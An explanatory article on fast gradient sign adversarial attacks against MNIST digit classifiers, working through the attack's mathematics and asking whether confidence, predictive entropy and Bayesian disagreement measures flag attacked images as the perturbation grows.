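# Fast gradient sign adversarial examples on MNIST: do entropy and confidence reveal them as the perturbation grows?

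## What do a digit classifier's confidence and entropy measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest ways to make one. In a single step, it moves every pixel of an image up or down by the same small amount, in the direction that most raises the classifier's error. Researchers have often tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where it can make a nearly perfect classifier get most digits wrong. A classifier also assigns probabilities to its possible answers. Do these probabilities indicate any uncertainty when an altered image fools the classifier?

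*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain cases to a human. Such a system could also catch attacked images if the classifier's uncertainty rises as the attack takes effect. Studies of this question mostly measure uncertainty by confidence and predictive entropy.

### The images

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a greyscale image of one digit, 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total). The writers were American high-school students and Census Bureau employees. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how the makers of MNIST prepared the images. The makers shrank each black-and-white scan to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in the 28 by 28 frame by its centre of gravity. The shrinking softened the edges of the strokes, which produced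 the grey values.

Most MNIST pixels are plain background or plain ink. On a scale from 0 (background) to 1 (full ink), *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) finds about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, so an attack that changes every pixel mostly changes background.

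Clean MNIST digits are easy to read. Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and it misread 0.82% of the official test images. The error was 1.08% on a further 50,000 test digits, which the dataset's makers had never distributed and Yadav and Bottou recovered. Nearly half of the official test set comes from only 48 Census employees with very neat handwriting. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all of the digits. Few clean images are therefore truly ambiguous, and a good classifier should start with very little doubt.

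### From scores to entropy

A neural network turns the 784 pixel values into ten class scores, or logits, one for each digit. Logits can be any size, so a final step called the softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of digit k and pₖ is its probability. Adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying them all by the same factor can change the probabilities a lot. If one logit is 4 and the other nine are 0, the top probability is 0.86. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.997 without changing the ranking of the digits.

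Confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities, the one that belongs to the predicted digit. Predictive entropy uses all ten:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one digit has probability 1 and is highest, at ln 10 (about 2.30) nats, when every digit has probability 0.1.

Two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If the top digit has probability 0.7 and one other digit has the remaining 0.3, the entropy is about 0.61 nats. If the remaining 0.3 is split equally among the other nine digits, the entropy is about 1.27 nats. The first pattern might come from a 4 that could pass for a 9, and the second from a smudge that looks somewhat like one digit and equally unlike the rest. The difference is much smaller at high confidence. With a top probability of 0.99, the same two patterns have entropies of 0.056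 and 0.078 nats.

Neither confidence nor entropy depends on the correct label. A network that reads a 3 as an 8 with probability 0.99 has the same confidence as one that reads a real 8 with probability 0.99, and the same entropy if the other nine probabilities match. Both measures may still carry some information about errors. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that the usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. Training therefore rewards a network for spreading its probability where the labels are uncertain. However, that average is taken over images like those in the training set, and an attacker supplies different ones.

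Gal and Ghahramani made a related objection to using softmax outputs as a measure of a model's certainty. A trained network is one of many functions that would fit the same data. Far from the data, these functions can differ widely, yet each may still produce a large logit and a probability close to 1. The output of a single network doesn't show this disagreement.

### Several predictions for one image

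Accounting for other plausible weight settings requires more than one prediction for the same image. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The distribution starts as a prior, and training data reshape it into a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. In principle, the prediction is an average over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. No one can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners draw a limited number of settings from an approximate posterior and average their outputs. One common approximation gives every weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of values to learn (see the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026).

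MC dropout takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the units don't rely too closely on one another. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the image through the network many times and averaging the results, and they showed mathematically that this approximates a kind of Bayesian model. They tried it on a LeNet trained on MNIST, randomly dropping half of the units before the last layer. The input was a handwritten 1, rotated in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the probabilities for the middle images ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the passes behind the answer "5" disagreed with one another.

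Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built deep ensembles by training several networks separately, usually five, and averaging their probabilities. Each network saw the full training set, but with different random starting weights and a different order of the data. An optional step adds FGSM images to the training, with a change of 1% of the pixel range. To compare the ensemble with MC dropout, they trained networks on MNIST and tested them on images of letters, for which no digit is the right answer. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose clearly as they added networks, while MC dropout still gave many letters an entropy close to 0. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

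Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this difference to where the sampled networks lie. Dropout and the common Bayesian approximations stay near one solution of the training problem, so their samples are variations on a single network. Separately trained networks tend to end up at different solutions, so they can disagree more. However, five networks take five times as much computation to train and five times as much space to store.

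### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Once there are several predictions for an image, its predictive entropy splits into two parts. Write p⁽ⁿ⁾ for the probabilities from draw n, out of N draws, and p̄ for their average. A "draw" can be one pass with dropout, one sample from a Bayesian network or one member of an ensemble. Then:

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

expected entropy = (1/N) Σₙ H(p⁽ⁿ⁾)

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(p⁽ⁿ⁾)

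Expected entropy is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the expected entropy, and it measures how much the predictions differ from each other. It is never negative, and it is zero when all draws give the same probabilities. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains that mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the network's weights from the image's true label.

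Two invented cases with ten draws each show why the split matters. In both, only two digits have any probability.

| Ten draws | Averaged probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.600 and 0.400 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Six give 0.98 and 0.02, four give 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.596 and 0.404 | 0.675 | 0.098 | 0.577 |

The averaged probabilities alone barely distinguish the two cases. In the first, every draw spreads the probability across digits to the same degree, as might happen with a sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A coin toss is similar, because an even split is the best possible forecast. This is aleatoric uncertainty. In the second case, each draw assigns almost all the probability to one digit, but the digit differs between draws. The training data evidently don't determine how to classify such an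 image. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

Some studies use simpler measures of disagreement. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reports the variation ratio, which is the share of draws whose predicted digit differs from the most common one. This ratio is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Other studies use the variance of the probabilities across draws. Smith and Gal showed that this variance, summed over the classes, is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the second case, the summed variance is 0.44 and the mutual information is 0.577.

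Smith and Gal also checked the distinction on real MNIST digits by blending pairs of images from different classes in two ways. First, they mixed the images pixel by pixel, which produced two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training set. Second, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Mixing the compressed codes produced plausible digits halfway between the two classes. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly level for the autoencoder blends, and the same contrast held over 3,000 random pairs.

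The split between ambiguity and ignorance is less clear than such results suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as ambiguity under one model and as ignorance under another. Mutual information also does not always vanish as data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates the part that more data of the same kind would remove from the part that only a richer kind of data could remove. Uncertainty about attacked digits may well fall in the second part, since another 60,000 clean scans would not necessarily settle how networks respond to altered ones.

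*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats another criticism from earlier work, that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. A standard way to represent complete ignorance is to scatter the draws evenly over all possible sets of ten probabilities, which gives a mutual information of only about 0.37 nats. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats when every draw is certain of one digit and the draws divide evenly among the ten digits.

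Mutual information also depends on the number of draws. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of draws or of classes, whichever is smaller, so five networks can give at most 1.61 nats. The paper also shows that mutual information and expected entropy stop varying independently once expected entropy falls below ln 2 divided by the number of draws, which is 0.069 nats for ten draws. In its experiments, mutual information's share of the total grew with more draws and fell in larger networks, to about 20% in the largest. Raw values from studies with different networks are therefore hard to compare.

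### Why researchers expected attacked images to cause disagreement

The expectation is based on the fact that real digits occupy a tiny region of the space of all 784-pixel images. Inside that region, the training data lead the sampled networks to similar answers, but outside it each network extrapolates differently. Smith and Gal hypothesized that adversarial examples lie outside. A person still sees a clear 3, so ambiguity should be low, but the networks were not trained on such patterns of faint changes, so their answers should differ, as in the second case above. Rawat and colleagues started from a similar idea. They accepted that a Bayesian network could give a wrong digit a high probability, but expected the disagreement among its draws to reveal the error.

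Evidence from other unfamiliar images only partly supports this. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on sets of small colour images and tested how well various measures detected images from a different set. A measure of disagreement came first in only one of 16 pairings, and total or expected entropy usually did better. Disagreement did better on familiar images that had been moderately blurred or otherwise corrupted, which is closer to what an attack does.

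Moreover, an attacker chooses a spot outside the familiar region deliberately. Smith and Gal point out that attacks work by lowering the probability of the current class or raising that of another, and that a prediction pushed far enough towards one wrong digit has low entropy. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it has to fall as well. If an attack brings the averaged prediction to 0.99 for the wrong digit, the entropy and the disagreement a detector could find are each at most 0.078 nats.

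## How does the fast gradient sign attack change an image?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions, although some researchers had suspected that extreme non-linearity was to blame. If they are right, a single gradient should be enough to find a damaging change. FGSM uses only one, whereas earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with a slow numerical search.

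### The calculation

For an image x with label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker adds this change to the image:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the perturbation strength. On an MNIST digit, the calculation has six steps:

1. The attacker runs the image through the network and gets ten probabilities.
2. The loss compares them with the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the labelled digit. It is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.
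3. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and gives the gradient. This is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and each is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel moves towards full ink. Training uses the same algorithm to change the weights so that the loss falls. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change so that the loss rises.
4. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient is exactly 0).
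5. The attacker multiplies the signs by ε and adds the result to the image.
6. Any pixel that is now below 0 or above 1 goes back to the nearest valid value. This is called clipping.

The table follows five invented pixels through an attack with ε = 0.25.

| Pixel | Clean value | Gradient | Change | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | +0.03 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
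| Background | 0 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Edge of a stroke | 0.60 | −0.002 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ink | 1 | +0.10 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ink | 1 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The sign step changes the stroke-edge pixel as much as the others, although its gradient is tiny. The second pixel has the largest gradient, but clipping cancels its change completely. Clipping often cancels changes on MNIST because about 90% of the pixels are close to 0 or 1. If the gradient signs were evenly split between positive and negative, clipping would cancel about 45% of all the changes.

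The original formula does not include clipping, and studies may differ on whether they apply it. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes clipping as an optional setting in CleverHans, a widely used software library of attacks. Without clipping, many background pixels end up at −ε, a value that no scan can contain. Two studies with the same ε can therefore test different images if only one of them clips.

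FGSM raises the loss, which makes a mistake more likely, but the network may still classify the digit correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore call the output a "candidate adversarial image" in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). An average entropy over all attacked digits includes both those that fooled the network and those that did not, and the proportion that fooled it changes as ε grows.

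The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled digit. FGSM pushes that probability down, but the formula doesn't determine whether the lost probability goes to one other digit or spreads over all nine. Entropy depends heavily on how the lost probability is distributed.

### Why the sign gives the best single step

Write gᵢ for the gradient at pixel i and ηᵢ for the change to that pixel. If the loss is close to linear around the image, then

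J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

Each pixel has its own term in the sum and its own limit, since ηᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. The attacker maximizes each term by moving the pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which makes the term ε|gᵢ|. The total rise in the loss is then ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. Even a pixel with a small gradient is moved the full distance, because moving it less would not let another pixel move further.

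If the attacker instead had to limit the overall length of the change, moving one pixel further would mean the other pixels could move less. The best step would then follow the gradient, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after the signed step is within order ε² of the largest loss that any allowed change can produce. Tripling ε can multiply this gap by about nine, so the guarantee is useful mainly for small changes.

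For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single weighted sum of the pixels, FGSM finds the change that raises the loss most when no pixel may move by more than ε. With class labels y = ±1 and a score w·x + b, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The sign of the loss gradient is −y · sign(w) at every image, so the direction stays the same throughout the step. The step lowers y(w·x + b) by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, the largest drop possible within the limit. FGSM remains optimal after clipping, because each pixel still ends at the most damaging value allowed by ε and the valid pixel range.

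Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST 3s and 7s, where ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also printed the pattern of signs as an image, which a person would not readily connect with 3s and 7s.

With ten digits, the attack is no longer exact, even for a linear classifier. Each digit has its own weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single change to the image usually can't align with all of them. The gradient combines the ten sets of weights according to the classifier's current probabilities, which shift as the image changes.

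### How small changes add up

A logit in a linear classifier is a weighted sum of pixels. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the logit rises by

ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. Suppose that all 784 weights have size 0.05 and that ε is 0.25. Each pixel then contributes only 0.0125, but together they shift the logit by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of that digit against any other by e^9.8, or about 18,000.

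Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is 0, and its standard deviation is

ε √(Σᵢwᵢ²) = 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35

The attack shifts the logit 28 times as far, although both changes move every pixel by the same amount and differ only in their pattern of signs. Clipping weakens the attack but doesn't close the gap. If it cancelled 45% of the pixel changes, the logit would still shift by about 5.4.

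The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves more generally that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to change the classifier's output, where d is the number of input values. If an attacker can only combine a random set of directions, 1% as many as there are input values, the smallest successful change is still only about ten times as long as the smallest change possible without that restriction.

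Random noise was also a poor substitute for FGSM in experiments on MNIST. When Rawat and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the digits, the accuracy of most of their Bayesian networks fell gradually, with the large drop coming only at a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, where the noise visibly damaged the images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±ε, and its error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training.

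The shift εmn grows in proportion to the number of pixels n only if the typical weight size m stays the same. Engineers usually start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that the signals inside it keep a steady size. A typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, and the shift grows as √n. With 784 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 1/28, or 0.036, which gives a shift of 7 at ε = 0.25. An image with twice the height and width has four times as many pixels, but the shift only doubles, to 14. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved this growth for almost all common network designs before training. In the paper's experiments, the growth persisted after training, though strong regularization (a penalty on the size of the gradients) reduced it.

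Many deep networks are nonlinear but are built from linear parts. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4 and plotted a trained network's ten logits as they varied ε. The curves consisted of long straight pieces, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner gradually blended each of 1,000 test images into an adversarial example. The logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

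### What a changed digit looks like

Before clipping, the change has an overall length of √(784ε²) = 28ε. A length of 1 corresponds to switching one pixel from background to full ink, and a length of 7 to switching 49 pixels. If clipping cancels 45% of the pixel changes, the length falls to about 21ε.

| ε | Length before clipping | Equivalent number of switched pixels | Least contrast left between ink and background |
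|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 196 | 0 |

These changes are long compared with those made by slower attacks. Carlini and Wagner searched for the shortest change that would turn an MNIST digit into a chosen wrong digit. The average length was 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit and 2.60 for the hardest. Much of the length of an FGSM change comes from pixels that matter little, because FGSM limits the change to each pixel and not the total.

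At ε = 0.1, a digit has faint grey speckles on its background and slightly paler patches in its strokes. At ε = 0.25 the speckles are obvious, but Goodfellow and colleagues say people can still read the digit easily. They justify this choice of ε by arguing that each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink", and a change of 0.25 cannot turn one into the other.

That defence fails at ε = 0.5 because background pixels can rise, and ink pixels can fall, to 0.5. An attacker could in principle turn any purely black-and-white digit into a uniform grey square. FGSM isn't designed to do this. If its signs were evenly split between positive and negative, the ink would average 0.75 and the background 0.25, and the digit would probably show through heavy speckling.

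Below this limit, simple rounding removes most of the attack. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a model that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, which makes it robust to changes of up to about 0.5. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calculates that at ε = 0.3 or less, the rounded versions of a clean and an attacked digit differ in at most 6% of their pixels. An ordinary network with rounding added misread at most 11.4% of digits under a many-step attack. The attacked image therefore still contains most of the information needed to identify the digit.

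However, a deliberately designed change of this size can alter the digit itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 100 test digits to look more like similar training images of other digits, keeping the change to each pixel within a limit ε. They counted a success when more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, an automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and manual editing on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. FGSM takes its pattern from a network's gradient rather than from another digit. Still, the original label becomes less reliable as ε approaches 0.5, and an uncertain answer may then be the right one.

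ε values from different studies may also not be directly comparable, because the pixel scales can differ. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, so their ε of 16 equals 0.063 on the scale used here.

### Choices that change the results

FGSM needs a label to compute the loss, and an attacker can use either the true label or the network's own prediction. The two are the same for about 99% of clean MNIST digits. The choice matters for the rest, because moving a misclassified digit away from its predicted label may correct the error.

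Using the true label to compute the attack causes another problem when the network has trained on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It was right on 76.6% of clean images, but on up to 88.7% of attacked ones. They believe the network learned to infer the true label from the simple pattern that FGSM adds, which depends on that label. They call this label leaking and recommend using the predicted label instead. On MNIST the effect was small, peaking at 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3.

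An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong digit by subtracting the signed gradient of that digit's loss from the image. Carlini and Wagner tried this with randomly chosen wrong digits. One-step FGSM reached the chosen digit in only 42% of cases, even though they tried many values of ε for each image.

**The network that supplies the gradient.** In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network and uses that network's gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on another network, and it often fools the target too, though less reliably. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, white-box FGSM made one fully connected MNIST network misread 92.4% of digits, while images made on four other networks fooled it 61% to 74% of the time.

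Goodfellow and colleagues use the linear argument to explain transfer. A change raises a network's loss if it points in broadly the same direction as the network's gradient. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change made for one roughly follows another's gradient. They also compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial images made using the deep network. When both were wrong, the two models gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This suggests that any detector that relies on disagreement between networks may work poorly.

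Some studies use both kinds of attack. Rawat and colleagues used white-box attacks to plot uncertainty against ε. For their detailed comparison of Bayesian networks, they generated the adversarial images on a separate ordinary network so that every model was tested on the same images.

**The number of steps.** FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and trusts it for the whole distance. An iterative attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each:

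xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its clean value and between 0 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but it usually runs from several random points near the image and keeps the best result.

The extra steps of an iterative attack would gain nothing if the loss were perfectly linear, but they gain a lot on real networks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, FGSM on ordinary MNIST networks reached only 17% to 25% of the loss that a strong iterative attack reached on convolutional networks, and 49% on a fully connected one, which was closer to linear. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest ε needed to produce the easiest wrong digit averaged 0.22 with one step and 0.14 with many. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a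 Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), PGD with 100 random starts reduced a plain MNIST network's accuracy to 2.4% at an ε of only 0.11.

These results don't contradict the evidence for linearity. Logits can follow nearly straight lines over much of the path while the best direction still changes, and small errors in direction matter more over a longer distance.

One-step attacks have the advantage of transferring better between networks than iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of an ImageNet classifier from different random starts. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy, 56% to 58% also fooled the other, compared with 41% to 46% for the basic iterative method. The researchers suggest that many small steps fit the change too closely to one network's weights.

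A compromise is to take a small random step and then one gradient step (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The random step helps most against networks trained on FGSM images, because such training can leave the loss sharply curved near each image, where the gradient is misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, it raised the error rate of one such MNIST network from 25.5% to 47.5%.

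### Attacking an averaged prediction

With a Bayesian network, the attacker must decide which draw's gradient to use. The natural target is the loss of the averaged prediction. For N draws, this loss is −ln[(1/N) Σₙ p⁽ⁿ⁾(y)], where p⁽ⁿ⁾(y) is the probability that draw n gives to the labelled digit. Rawat and colleagues worked out its gradient:

∇ₓ J(p̄, y) = Σₙ p⁽ⁿ⁾(y) ∇ₓ J⁽ⁿ⁾ / Σₙ p⁽ⁿ⁾(y)

J⁽ⁿ⁾ = −ln p⁽ⁿ⁾(y) is the loss of draw n alone. The gradient of the averaged loss is −Σₙ ∇ₓ p⁽ⁿ⁾(y) / Σₙ p⁽ⁿ⁾(y), and the gradient of each probability is −p⁽ⁿ⁾(y) ∇ₓ J⁽ⁿ⁾. Substituting the second expression into the first gives the formula. The attacker then takes the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by ε, as before.

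The result is a weighted average of the draws' gradients, with more weight on draws that give the right digit a higher probability. If two draws give the right digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gradient gets 90% of the weight because its draw contributes 90% of the average probability. Rawat and colleagues used 100 draws for the gradient and 100 for the prediction. They also tried an unweighted average of the gradients, and the uncertainty measures behaved similarly.

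A simpler method is to take the gradient from a single draw, such as one pass through a network with dropout on. This is a weaker attack on the average, because the signs fit that draw's weights and only partly fit the others. In the linear example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.25, a second draw might have weights of the same size whose signs match the first draw's at only 75% of the pixels. Then 588 pixels raise its logit and 196 lower it, so the logit rises by 4.9 instead of 9.8.

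The weakness can also distort the uncertainty measures. An attack aimed at one draw may fool that draw but not others, creating disagreement that a better attack might avoid. How much this matters depends on how similar the draws are. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve separately trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when they targeted all twelve networks together and 87.9% when they targeted just one, so even separately trained networks shared most of the vulnerability.

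## What happens to an ordinary network as the perturbation grows?

An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights and gives one prediction per image, so its entropy depends only on how an attack changes its ten logits. A linear classifier with two classes is the easiest case to work out, because FGSM changes its score at a constant rate as the perturbation grows. Its entropy rises until the predicted class changes, then falls.

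### One image and two classes

Let m be the clean image's margin, which is the score in favour of the right class, y(w·x + b). A positive margin means a correct answer. FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the margin under attack is

t = m − ε‖w‖₁

The right class then has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and the entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). As ε grows, the entropy changes at the rate

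dH/dε = ‖w‖₁ · t · p(1 − p)

Every factor except t is always positive, so entropy rises while the classifier is right (t above 0) and falls once it is wrong (t below 0). It peaks at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, where the two classes are equally likely.

The table uses invented values, m = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 40. If 784 weights had an average absolute value of 0.05, ‖w‖₁ would be about 40.

| ε | Margin | Probability of the right class | Confidence | Entropy |
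|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.040 |
| 0.0625 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.269 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.1875 | −2.5 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.269 |
| 0.25 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.040 |

At ε = 0.25 the classifier misclassifies the image with exactly the confidence and entropy it had on the clean image. Entropy is above 0.5 nats only when ε is between about 0.09 and 0.16, so an attacker can avoid this range by taking a larger step.

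The size of the weights affects the entropy without affecting the accuracy. If m and ‖w‖₁ both double, the classifier still changes its answer at ε = 0.125, but the high-entropy range is half as wide. At both ε = 0 and ε = 0.25, the entropy drops from 0.040 to 0.0005 nats.

The table leaves out clipping. If all the weights had the same size and clipping cancelled 45% of the pixel changes, the margin would fall by 22ε instead of 40ε. At ε = 0.25 the entropy would then be 0.66 nats, close to its peak. Two researchers with the same classifier and the same ε could therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them clipped the images.

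### Averages over many images

Studies usually plot an average over a whole test set, whose images have different margins. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows the same attack on three images with margins of 2, 5 and 8.

| ε | Margins | Right answers | Average confidence | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 0.958 | 0.136 |
| 0.05 | 0, 3, 6 | 2, and 1 tie | 0.817 | 0.300 |
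| 0.125 | −3, 0, 3 | 1, and 1 tie | 0.802 | 0.358 |
| 0.2 | −6, −3, 0 | 0, and 1 tie | 0.817 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | −8, −5, −2 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.136 |

As the perturbation grows, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, while average entropy rises and then returns to its starting value. The average peaks at only 0.358 nats because the entropies of the three images peak at different perturbation strengths (0.05, 0.125 and 0.2).

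With many images, the average entropy at a given ε depends mainly on how many images are close to changing their label. The same images determine how fast the accuracy is falling. If the margins are widely spread, the two quantities are roughly proportional:

average entropy ≈ (π²/3) / ‖w‖₁ × (rise in error rate per unit of ε)

The factor π²/3, about 3.29, is the area under the entropy curve over all possible margins. If the error rate rises by 30 percentage points as ε goes from 0.15 to 0.20, it rises at a rate of 6 per unit of ε. With ‖w‖₁ = 40, the average entropy in that range would be about 0.5 nats. On this account, average entropy is highest where accuracy falls fastest, and it is low again by the time nearly every answer is wrong.

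### From two classes to ten digits

This account applies to real networks only if their logits also move in nearly straight lines as ε grows. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, using a version of FGSM that follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. For every MNIST test image, they calculated the ε at which the logits would cross if they moved in straight lines, and compared it with the smallest ε that actually changed the network's answer. The two values agreed closely when the actual value was small, and less well when it was large.

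Cubuk and colleagues also trained thousands of different networks on MNIST. At small ε, the extra error caused by FGSM grew almost in proportion to ε, whatever the network's design. They explain this by the gap between the two highest logits on clean images, which serves as the margin. Some images always have a gap close to zero, and the error at a given ε is roughly the share of images whose gap the attack can close.

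In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at ε below about 0.2, the first class to overtake the original answer was the one ranked second on the clean image. If the other eight digits have almost no probability when these two tie, the entropy is about ln 2, as in the two-class model. A tie among more digits gives a higher peak, such as ln 5 (1.61 nats) for five digits or ln 10 (2.30 nats) for all ten.

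In Goodfellow and colleagues' plot for an image of a 4, the ten logits moved apart and the predictions became extreme as ε increased beyond the crossing. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so it soon stops increasing noticeably even as the logits continue to move apart. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) demonstrates this effect on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Averaged over 1,000 images, the highest logit kept growing during an iterative attack long after the softmax output had levelled off. The paper therefore uses a threshold on the logits to look for attacked images.

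### Accuracy and confidence on MNIST

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (*Evasion Attacks*, 2026) measured how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the MNIST training set and attacked it with FGSM and with 20-step PGD, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
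| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Under FGSM, accuracy fell fastest between perturbation sizes of 0.15 and 0.20. Under the linear model, average entropy would peak in that range and be lower at 0.30, but Hummel and colleagues don't report average entropy, so we can't check this against their results.

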